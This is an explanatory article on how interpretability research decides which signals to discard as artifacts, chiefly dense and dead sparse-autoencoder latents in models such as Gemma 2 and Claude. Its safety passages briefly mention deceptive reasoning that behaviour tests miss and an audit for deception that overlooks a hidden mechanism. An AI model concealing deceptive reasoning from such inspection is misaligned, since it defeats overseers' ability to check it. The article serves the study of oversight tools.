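# How interpretability methods decide which signals to discard as artifacts

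## How interpretability tools read a model, and where signals are dropped

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, look for structure in them, and alter some of them to see how the output changes. Safety motivates much of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests of outward behaviour can miss deceptive reasoning that never shows in the output, while examining the internals might catch it.

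Researchers commonly drop some signals when they analyze a network, often because they consider these signals artifacts, meaning by-products of the method or of the network's design. The dropped signals include units in the analysis that respond to a large share of all words or to none, coordinates with values far larger than the rest, and the first token of a text, which often looks unlike all the others. The reason for dropping them holds in some cases but not in others. Judging a case requires knowing roughly how a network processes text, what the standard tools do to the recorded numbers, and what the researcher means by "artifact".

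### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a vision transformer the tokens are small patches of an image. Each layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, so the vector for a token after layer ℓ is a running sum:

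h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that the attention and MLP blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation is the vector at one point in the network for one token, very often the residual stream between two layers.

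An attention block consists of several heads. For the current token, a head computes a score s_j for each token j up to and including the current one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

An attention head's weights are all positive and sum to one, and the head mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. The head must therefore distribute its full weight among the available tokens, even if no earlier token is relevant to the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its only weight is one in every text.

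The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates: (3, 4) has norm 5. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the version that the Llama models use, leaving out a learned scale factor:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. Normalisation preserves only the direction of h, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. With d = 4, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is unchanged, whereas (100, 1, 1, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their framework, reasoning that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling that varies with the norm. Leaving it out matters most for vectors or coordinates of unusual size, which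 include several of the signals that researchers discard.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular alternative starts from the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of many directions, each with its own meaning, of which only a few are present at a time. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Write x for an activation. The encoder turns x into a much longer vector f, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

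f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b hold learned numbers, and σ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Each entry of f is a latent and has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. x̂ is therefore a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. The notation follows *Gemma Scope* by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who released SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They call the SAE's units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts that the model itself may represent. Many other papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a fact about the SAE for a fact about the model.

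Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, subject to a constraint that keeps most latents at zero. Without the constraint, the SAE could copy x by using as many latents as it liked, and the copy would be no easier to interpret than the original. Three forms of the constraint are common:

- L1 adds a penalty to the loss in proportion to the sum of the latents' values. It also pulls every active latent towards zero, an effect known as shrinkage.
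- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero whenever it falls below a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent.

The L0 of an activation is the number of latents that are not zero for it, and papers usually report the mean over many tokens. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is not zero. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to the mean L0, so in a larger dictionary with the same mean L0, latents fire less often on average.

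*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE with 33,554,432 latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model, and found fewer than 300 of them active on the average token. The average latent therefore fires less than once in 110,000 tokens. A latent that fires on one token in ten is more than ten thousand times as active as that average.

### Probes, steering and ablation

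A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with known labels, such as those from true and false statements. It learns a direction w and an offset b, and classifies each activation x by the value of w·x + b. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may never read that direction. A flexible enough probe can even succeed on noise. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and reporting how much better the real one does.

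In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. The direction may be a latent's column in W_dec, or the difference between mean activations on two contrasting sets of examples. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has causal influence. But the shift may come through pathways the researcher did not intend, so steering alone does not establish what the direction does in normal operation.

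Ablation takes a signal away. The researcher sets a latent, a coordinate or a whole component to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. To ablate a single direction w, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing or replacing a signal makes the model worse at a task, the signal contributed to that task. If performance doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the signal didn't contribute, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. The result also depends on what replaces the signal. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that setting the entire residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

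### One activation through a typical study

We can follow the token "Bridge" in the input "The Golden Gate Bridge is orange" through a study of Claude 3 Sonnet like that of Templeton and colleagues, with some steps from other work.

The model computes a residual-stream vector for "Bridge" after every layer. Templeton and colleagues recorded the vector halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts. This leaves out anything the model represents only in earlier or later layers.

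The next filter removes activations by token position. "Bridge" passes because it is in the middle of a sentence. Lieberum and colleagues collected no activations from the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, or from padding, which is filler that brings texts to equal length. They also masked these tokens when they scored the finished SAEs. The start marker is the first token, so the SAE is neither trained nor scored on what the model computes there.

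The researcher then adjusts for the size of the activations, because raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, which would throw off the training loss. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all activations by one number, chosen to give them a standard average length, and Lieberum and colleagues did much the same. A vector ten times as long as its neighbours stays ten times as long after this scaling. Gao and colleagues instead subtracted the mean of each vector's coordinates and then rescaled the vector to norm 1, which removes any information its length carried. A harsher option is to discard vectors with outlying norms.

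The encoder now reduces "Bridge" to a short list of active latents. One of them, in the largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The full dictionary needs sorting before anyone can study it. About 65% of the latents in this SAE were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Other latents fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines dense latents as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. It is hard to tell what a dense latent represents from the tokens on which it fires, so it is a natural candidate for exclusion.

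Millions of latents remain, so researchers rank them by strength on the prompt, effect on the output or apparent relevance to the topic, and leave the low-ranked ones unexamined. Even for the latents they examine, readers mostly see the texts that produce the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each latent with texts from the 20 that activated it most, and linked to a larger random sample. They chose the four latents in their opening demonstration because they were straightforward to interpret, and warned that these four were not representative.

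Together, the active latents do not rebuild the "Bridge" vector exactly, and the difference, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error. In all three SAEs in this study, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. An account that lists only latents omits this error.

A researcher who wants to know how the model gets from "Bridge" to its next word may then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Error nodes in the graph represent the reconstruction error at each place and have no description. The full graph is usually too large to read, so the researcher prunes the nodes and connections that seem to matter least. The researcher ends up explaining only a small selection of latents, from an activation that had already lost information at nearly every step.

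### Three meanings of "artifact"

A researcher who calls one of these discarded signals an artifact may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

Calling a signal an artifact may mean that the tool produced it. In shrinkage, for example, an L1 penalty can give a latent a low value even though the concept is clearly present. Absorption is another example. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for that word has taken over part of its direction. The gap is in the SAE, and a probe on the same activations can still find the initial letter. Chance in training also affects which latents appear. When researchers retrain an SAE on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the latents recur. In all these cases, changing the tool should change the signal.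 Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ask whether dense latents are a by-product of how SAEs learn or reflect signals that are present in the residual stream most of the time.

A different claim is that the architecture produced the signal. In that case, the signal exists in the model because of a design choice, such as where the normalisation step is placed. Any adequate tool will find it, so switching to another SAE will not make it go away. Testing the claim requires training a model with a different design.

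Finally, the signal may be real and useful to the model but irrelevant to the question being studied. For example, a latent that tracks a token's distance from the start of the sentence is irrelevant to a study of what the model knows about bridges, but it may be the main finding in a study of how the model decides where to put a full stop.

A signal can be an artifact in one of these senses and not in another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, and attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The two tend to occur on the same tokens. The team calls this overlap largely an artifact of the architecture, and found that they could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. But no SAE or probe produced the extreme values, and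 in models of the usual design they act like extra parameters by giving the affected token a nearly constant vector across many layers. Someone studying how the model represents bridges can reasonably ignore that vector, but an engineer who wants to store activations in fewer bits has to account for it because extreme values make such compression harder.

So evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, evidence that a design choice causes a signal does not show that a model trained with that design can work without the signal.

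### Two possible mistakes

A researcher deciding whether to keep or drop a signal can make two kinds of mistake, and one is to explain noise as if it were a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions predictive of social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness, since probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating the uncertainty. Filters on odd-looking signals partly guard against this mistake, because researchers may be tempted to invent an explanation for a unit without a clear pattern.

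The other mistake is to discard a part that the model uses. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE latents most relevant to malicious properties and finds none that contributes to deception. The result covers only those 1,000 latents, so the mechanism may still be in a lower-ranked latent, in a part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, or at a position that the team did not record.

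Stricter filters make researchers less likely to report a mechanism that doesn't exist, but more likely to discard a real signal. The right balance depends on the purpose. Missing some interpretable directions does little harm when the goal is to show that SAEs can find them at all, but in an audit meant to rule out deception, a single omission can make the conclusion false. Omissions are also harder for outsiders to catch, because a discarded signal may get at most a sentence in the training details, while an invented mechanism appears in the published result, where others can test it.

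## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

An SAE should describe each token with a few latents that each stand for something specific. Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, fit that aim badly. Removing them gives a cleaner dictionary if SAE training creates them, but it hides part of the language model's computation if they reflect something the model computes on almost every token.

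### Why researchers distrusted dense latents

Distrust of these latents grew in 2024, as researchers began to replace the L1 penalty with other ways of keeping latents sparse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) compared standard L1 SAEs with TopK SAEs and with Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Both newer types reconstructed activations better at a given L0. But a TopK SAE with an L0 of only 20 had 54 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, while an L1 SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13. In a TopK run with an L0 of 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and the team could make little sense of them.

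The team responded by training sparser SAEs, in which the dense latents did not seem pathological. Anthropic had earlier given up on a tanh-based penalty that improved reconstruction but produced dense latents and made the dictionary harder to interpret. The team now thought this penalty might have been less harmful than it had believed.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, saw a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Their JumpReLU SAEs and the TopK SAEs had more dense latents than Gated SAEs, and the dense latents tended to be less interpretable. Fewer than 0.06% of latents were dense, or at most about 80 in a dictionary of 131,000. They make up a larger share of the dictionary's activity, since 80 latents that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens supply at least eight active latents for the average token.

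Some evidence from the same year suggested that dense latents were more than noise. Gao and colleagues looked at the densest latents of several SAEs, trained in different ways on one layer of the small language model GPT-2. The two densest latents were the same in every SAE. One fired on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, while the other fired on about 35% and was stronger early in the text. A latent for the first token and one for repetition also recurred. Accidents of training would be unlikely to recur so regularly. Still, when the team sampled activations of the first-token and repetition latents at random, most looked unrelated to each other.

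Automatic labels make the problem worse because they are often based on the strongest activations, which are a tiny part of a dense latent's activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists latents that fire on more than 90% of tokens. One is labeled as mentions of climate change and its impacts, yet it fires on over 96% of tokens. The label is clearly wrong, but that doesn't show whether the latent is noise.

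### A penalty on firing frequency

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train dense latents away. They first explained why the usual penalty lets them form. Write p_i for the firing frequency of latent i in a training batch, M for the number of latents and λ for the strength of the penalty. Since the firing frequencies add up to the mean L0, the L0 penalty for the batch is

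λ (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M) = λ M p̄

where p̄ is the mean frequency. Only the mean appears in the result. Suppose one SAE has two latents that fire on 1% and 19% of tokens, and another has two that both fire on 10%. The mean is 10% in each case, so the L0 penalty is the same. If the uneven pair reconstructs the activations slightly better, training will favour it. TopK has the same blind spot, because it fixes how many latents fire on each token and leaves open how the firing is shared out.

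The squares of the frequencies do differ. The mean square is (0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 0.0181 for the uneven pair and 0.01 for the even pair. Smith and colleagues therefore added a quadratic term to the penalty:

λ Σ_i p_i (1 + p_i / p_0)

The constant p_0 is the firing frequency at which the quadratic term equals the linear one. With p_0 = 0.1 and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.562 for the uneven pair and 0.4 for the even pair, whereas the L0 penalty was 0.2 for both. The slope of the new penalty is 1 + 2p_i/p_0, so a small increase in firing frequency raises it 4.8 times as much as it would raise the L0 penalty for the latent at 19%, but only 1.2 times as much for the latent at 1%.

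The ordinary term is meant to protect rare latents. The mean squared frequency equals the square of the mean frequency plus the variance. At a fixed mean, a purely quadratic penalty would therefore push all latents towards the same frequency, and the dictionary would lose its rare latents along with its dense ones.

The team trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution nearly unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suspected that removing dense latents might eliminate JumpReLU's whole advantage over Gated SAEs, but that did not happen on this layer.

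The team also changed how it scored interpretability. In the usual automated test, a language model writes an explanation of a latent from example texts, and then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on other texts. The score s_i is the correlation between predicted and actual values, and most studies average it over latents. But someone who reads a random token's active latents will meet the dense ones far more often than the rest. Smith and colleagues recommended also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

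Σ_i p_i s_i / Σ_i p_i

If 999 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, and one more fires on half of all tokens and scores 0, the plain average score is about 0.80, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.53.

Plain averages showed no clear difference between the types of SAE. Weighted scores generally fell as L0 rose, but SAEs with the new penalty became more interpretable again at high L0, and the team could not explain why. Gated SAEs had the best weighted scores at low L0. Latents that fired more often tended to score lower at every level of sparsity.

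Smith and colleagues were unsure whether their new SAEs were an improvement. They had not tried them on practical tasks such as steering. The penalty might split one uninterpretable dense latent into several sparser ones that are just as hard to interpret. They also doubted whether dense latents should be removed at all, since some might be meaningful directions that nobody had managed to interpret.

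A reader pressed this last point in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that introduces the penalty. The reader suggested that dense latents might be basis directions of a dense subspace, a space of two or more dimensions in which the model writes something on nearly every token. Any one direction in that subspace could look meaningless alone. Splitting the subspace into sparser latents would raise the interpretability score but make the dictionary a less accurate description of the model. One reply called this plausible. Another defended improvised training methods as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do so.

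Readers have more reason to doubt the weighted score, because it improves when an SAE loses frequent latents that people cannot interpret, whether or not those latents correspond to anything in the model. We therefore can't tell from better scores whether dense latents are artifacts.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues investigated the question by changing the SAE's training data. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found its dense latents. They then zeroed the part of every activation that lies in the subspace spanned by these latents' directions, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the procedure with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

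The new SAE had almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still had plenty. If training produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have had about as many as the old one. The number of dense latents also leveled off early in training, so longer training would not have removed them.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but weaker evidence about what that is. The subspace could hold a few properties that the model represents all the time, or many sparse features that lie close together, and zeroing it would remove either. The experiment also covers only one layer, and dense latents are more common in the last two layers than in the middle of the model.

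*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper from the same line of research, reports that training the SAE from a different random seed gives different dense latents that span nearly the same subspace. This is possible because many different pairs of directions can span the same plane. A researcher who compares individual latents between runs would call them unstable and miss that the subspace they span barely changes.

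*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, across a whole dictionary, latents that do not recur between seeds fire less often on average than those that do. Explanations of the non-recurring latents also mention surface details such as capital letters and punctuation more often. Dense latents make up so little of a dictionary that this average is weak evidence about them in particular, but it does mean that frequent firing is not a general sign that a latent arose by chance.

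### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so one latent can only represent half of a line through activation space. If the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative, the SAE needs two latents, one for each sign. If that quantity is present on every token, the two latents divide the tokens between them, so both are likely to be dense.

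Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i, they compared its encoder and decoder vectors with those of every other latent j and took the largest product of the two cosine similarities:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [ sim(enc_i, enc_j) · sim(dec_i, dec_j) ]

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Two near-copies of a latent would score just as high, but the team found none. The score rose with firing frequency, and most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also appeared in GPT-2, in other layers of Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

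Gao and colleagues had also noticed opposing latents in GPT-2, but they conjectured that the less dense latent of a pair cancels spurious activations of the denser one, which would make the pair a symptom of failed training. Cancelling requires both latents to fire on the same token, and according to the workshop paper, paired latents never do. In the SAEs it covers, this favours the view that each pair represents a single quantity, with one latent for each sign.

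Pairs also help explain why dense latents are hard to interpret one at a time. If the model records how far a token is from the start of a text, one latent might fire in the first half and its partner in the second. Neither has a topic, so a sample of texts for either latent would show all sorts of words. The pattern appears only when both latents are plotted on one scale against position.

### Six classes of dense latent

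Sun and colleagues then studied what the dense latents represent in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents per layer. They describe six classes and give an automatic test for each.

| Class | What the latents follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
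| Context-binding | An idea in the current text, which differs from text to text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the predicted way |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character |
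| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | This grouping predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The team chose these cut-offs as reasonable ones for an overview, and a few latents pass more than one test.

The evidence is most direct for position latents. For 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the researchers compared the activation's value along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond when the researchers inserted line breaks purely for formatting, so they seem to track real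 paragraphs. It makes sense for this information to be dense, because a model that has to predict when a sentence will end needs the sentence's current length at every token.

Context-binding latents suggest that what a latent means can depend on the text. In the middle layers, some pairs of these latents fire on long stretches of text, with one replacing the other when the topic changes. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from passages about looking for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference.

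To test whether these latents affect the output, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text, first without steering and then with steering towards each latent of a pair. A second language model judged which latent's earlier passages each continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the judge could not decide in 2–5% of cases when the comparison passages came from the same text, but in 53–80% of cases when they came from other texts. The latents may therefore act like labels that the model reuses for whatever it is currently tracking, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out that each one has a single abstract meaning that nobody has recognised yet.

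Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, where 21 of the 114 latents that passed the test were dense. Those 21 made up about a fifth of the layer's dense latents. Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the token the model is about to predict, rather than the token it has just read. Some promote or suppress short tokens that start with a given letter, while sparser ones cover longer beginnings such as "br".

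To study meaningful-word latents, the team used about 200,000 tokens of text with grammatical labels. They measured how well each word category predicted firing by its AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. No narrow category, such as verbs, predicted firing well. The broad group of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs reached about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, a decent match that still leaves much of the firing unexplained.

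The PCA class describes geometry. One antipodal pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction that accounts for the most variation in the activations. The other dense latents mostly do not cover the next few components. The team does not know what the pair means, but changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size neither removes it nor adds many more like it.

The dense subspace as a whole also changes with depth. It is similar across layers 0–4, shifts to a different subspace that is stable across layers 10–22, and changes again in the last few layers. Randomly chosen sets of sparser latents have almost no overlap between layers. The shifts in the dense subspace are consistent with a model that represents structure in early layers, ideas in middle layers and properties of its output in the last layers.

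### How nullspace latents change the model's confidence

Nullspace latents are the best example of a signal that researchers using the usual methods could mistake for noise. Their activations on individual tokens show no clear pattern, and they mostly promote odd token fragments that were rare in the model's training data. But some of them affect the model's confidence in its next token.

At the end of the network, the model normalises the residual-stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The matrix amplifies some directions of the vector strongly and others hardly at all. Earlier research had found that the weakest directions still carry a substantial part of the vector's length, which is odd because the final multiplication makes so little use of them.

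Sun and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to find the ten directions that the matrix amplifies least. In layer 25, only 0.4% of latents had more than 0.2 of their encoder vector in these directions. Three quarters of those latents were dense, accounting for 40% of the layer's dense latents.

Such latents can affect the output indirectly, through normalisation. In a simplified model with three coordinates, the first two are the scores for two possible next tokens, A and B, and the unembedding matrix ignores the third. The vector (3, 0, 4) has norm 5, so RMSNorm multiplies it by √3/5. The scores become about 1.04 and 0, and softmax gives A a probability of 74%. Setting the third coordinate to zero reduces the norm to 3 and raises the multiplier to √3/3. The scores become about 1.73 and 0, and the probability of A rises to 85%.

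The ignored third coordinate makes the vector longer without favouring A or B, so normalisation shrinks both scores and brings the probabilities closer together. In this example, removing the coordinate lowers entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0.83 to 0.61 bits. A model could use such a direction to control its overall confidence.

To see whether Gemma does this, the team removed the information along each nullspace latent's direction and measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. They compared the results with those for 50 randomly chosen latents. Some nullspace latents, notably latent 14325, had a much larger effect than the random ones. The activation of latent 14325 together with its antipodal partner, latent 13748, also correlates strongly with the model's output entropy. Removing this pair's information lowered the entropy, as in the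 simplified example.

To test whether the effect passed through normalisation, the researchers repeated the ablation but held the normalisation multiplier at its original value. In the simplified example, this would leave the probabilities at 74% and 26%, because the multiplier stays at √3/5 whatever happens to the third coordinate. In Gemma, the change in entropy became much smaller, so most of the effect seems to pass through normalisation.

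Some nullspace latents made almost no difference to entropy, so the finding does not extend to the entire class. Sun and colleagues only speculate about what these latents do, suggesting for example that they carry a signal related to attention sinks. For latent 14325 and its partner, though, the evidence includes a correlation, an ablation and a check of the mechanism, which is more than most interpretable sparse latents have.

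### Dense latents in a transcoder

Anthropic came to a similar view in *Circuits Updates* (2025) after examining the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, which it had trained to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

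The team found plausible interpretations for six of the ten dense latents, though it had often assumed that such latents were noise or background activity. Most concerned basic properties of text. One latent responded to content words, another to newlines and a third to commas. Two more tracked whether a sentence was likely to end at the current point. The team was surprised that such latents existed, because it might have expected a transcoder with 30 million latents to split each one into many sparser, more specific latents.

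The dense latents in the transcoder did not form antipodal pairs. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had fairly similar output directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The similarity was only −0.14 even between the two latents closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence can end and one for places where it is unlikely to.

This does not contradict the results from SAEs, because SAEs and transcoders describe different things. Two opposite SAE latents describe the two ends of one line in the activations, whereas a transcoder latent describes a step of computation in which the model detects one thing and writes another. The model can respond in unrelated ways to opposite conditions, such as "the sentence can end here" and "the sentence can't end here". Pairing is therefore a clue to how SAEs represent a signed quantity, and the lack of a partner is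 no reason to suspect that a dense latent is an artifact.

Anthropic presented the check as preliminary, and it covers only ten latents. The interpretations are the team's best guesses from reading examples, without the ablations that Sun and colleagues ran. The four latents without an interpretation may be noise, or they may be interpretable only as a group, because together they span a meaningful subspace.

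### Mixtures and the choice of L0

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they studied. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they had no reliable way to tell a mixture from a property that is always present. Even when the subspace is real, the SAE may learn the wrong directions within it. Dense latents are often active together, so the SAE can reconstruct the same activations from many different combinations of them, and its training does little to favour the combination the model uses. The overlap between sentence and paragraph latents may be an example, since full stops and line breaks tend to occur together and one latent can end up tracking some of each.

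A badly chosen L0 is one possible source of mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial activations built from 50 known features. The features' firing frequencies ranged from 5% to 34.5%, and an average of 11 were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. About four fifths of these features are dense by the usual definition, so a correct SAE in this setting must have many dense latents.

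With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed features that tended to occur together, and the most frequent features were affected most. Training encourages this because, when only five latents may fire, a latent that combines parts of several features recovers more of the activation than one that represents a single feature. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same limit had 4.88. An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many others were correct.

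These results complicate Anthropic's 2024 advice to respond to uninterpretable dense latents by making the SAE sparser. A sparser SAE has fewer of these latents, but an L0 below the right value can distort the latents for frequent features and perhaps make them look even more like noise. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used small groups of latents as probes in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, an L0 of around 200 gave the best results. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. Their metric for choosing L0 is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the exact optimum. In one Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, so a single L0 may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

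Their experiments make it likely that some dense latents are distorted versions of real, frequent features, but they do not directly show that a wrong L0 creates dense latents in language models. The PCA pair in Gemma is less likely to result from a wrong L0, since it persisted at every L0 value that Sun and colleagues tried.

Google DeepMind has kept a form of the frequency penalty. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for five sizes of Gemma 3, with target L0s between 10 and 150. Their main penalty keeps the number of active latents near the target, and a secondary one acts on latents that fire too often. Researchers who use these SAEs will therefore see few dense latents, regardless of how many signals the model computes on every token. If Smith and colleagues were right to worry about splitting, a signal such as the one that controls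 Gemma 2's confidence could be spread over several sparser latents, and ablating any one of them might have little effect.

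## Latents that never or almost never fire

Some latents stay at zero on every token of a test sample, or fire on only a few tokens in millions. Researchers readily discard them, since a latent that never fires offers no examples to read. Many silent latents are by-products of SAE training, but others respond to things that are rare, and researchers cannot always distinguish the two by checking a limited amount of text.

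### Dead neurons, dead latents and rare latents

A dead neuron is part of the model and exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE on it. In some transformers, the neurons in the MLP blocks use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero. A neuron whose input is negative on every token of a large sample therefore contributes nothing to the model's output on that sample. Many newer models use smoother functions that rarely give exactly zero, so their neurons can be weak on all text without being strictly dead.

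A dead latent is part of the SAE, and deleting it changes neither the model nor the reconstructions of the sample. Early notes by Anthropic call the units of an SAE "neurons", so their "dead neurons" are dead latents, not neurons in the model.

A rare latent may fire only once in a million tokens, perhaps on the name of a particular town. In a small enough sample it looks the same as a dead latent, so whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text the researcher checked.

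### Attempts to revive dead latents

A dead latent tends to stay dead because training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, and the weights of a latent that is zero on every token have no effect on the reconstruction. In early SAE work, researchers addressed this by resampling, which meant periodically giving dead latents new weights during training that pointed towards activations the SAE reconstructed badly.

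In January 2024 Anthropic proposed a replacement called ghost gradients, which treats a latent as dead once it has not fired for two million tokens. The SAE makes a second pass with only the dead latents, using an exponential function in place of ReLU so that even a very negative input gives a small positive output. The method scales the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the reconstruction error and adds the mismatch between the two to the loss. This trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The method left very few dead latents, often none, but roughly doubled the compute needed for training.

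A month later, Anthropic reported that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing it made the results worse. Initial tests on larger models showed little benefit from ghost gradients. By April 2024, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training.

The problem came back with larger dictionaries. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the share of dead latents rose from about 2% with one million latents to 35% with four million and 65% with 34 million. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents.

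Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. To prevent this, they set each latent's initial encoder weights equal to its decoder direction and added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains a fixed number of the most active dead latents to reconstruct the current error. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4, were dead. A later recipe, which Anthropic published in January 2025, applies a small penalty whenever a latent fails to fire. It also sets the starting offsets so that about 10,000 latents initially fire on each activation.

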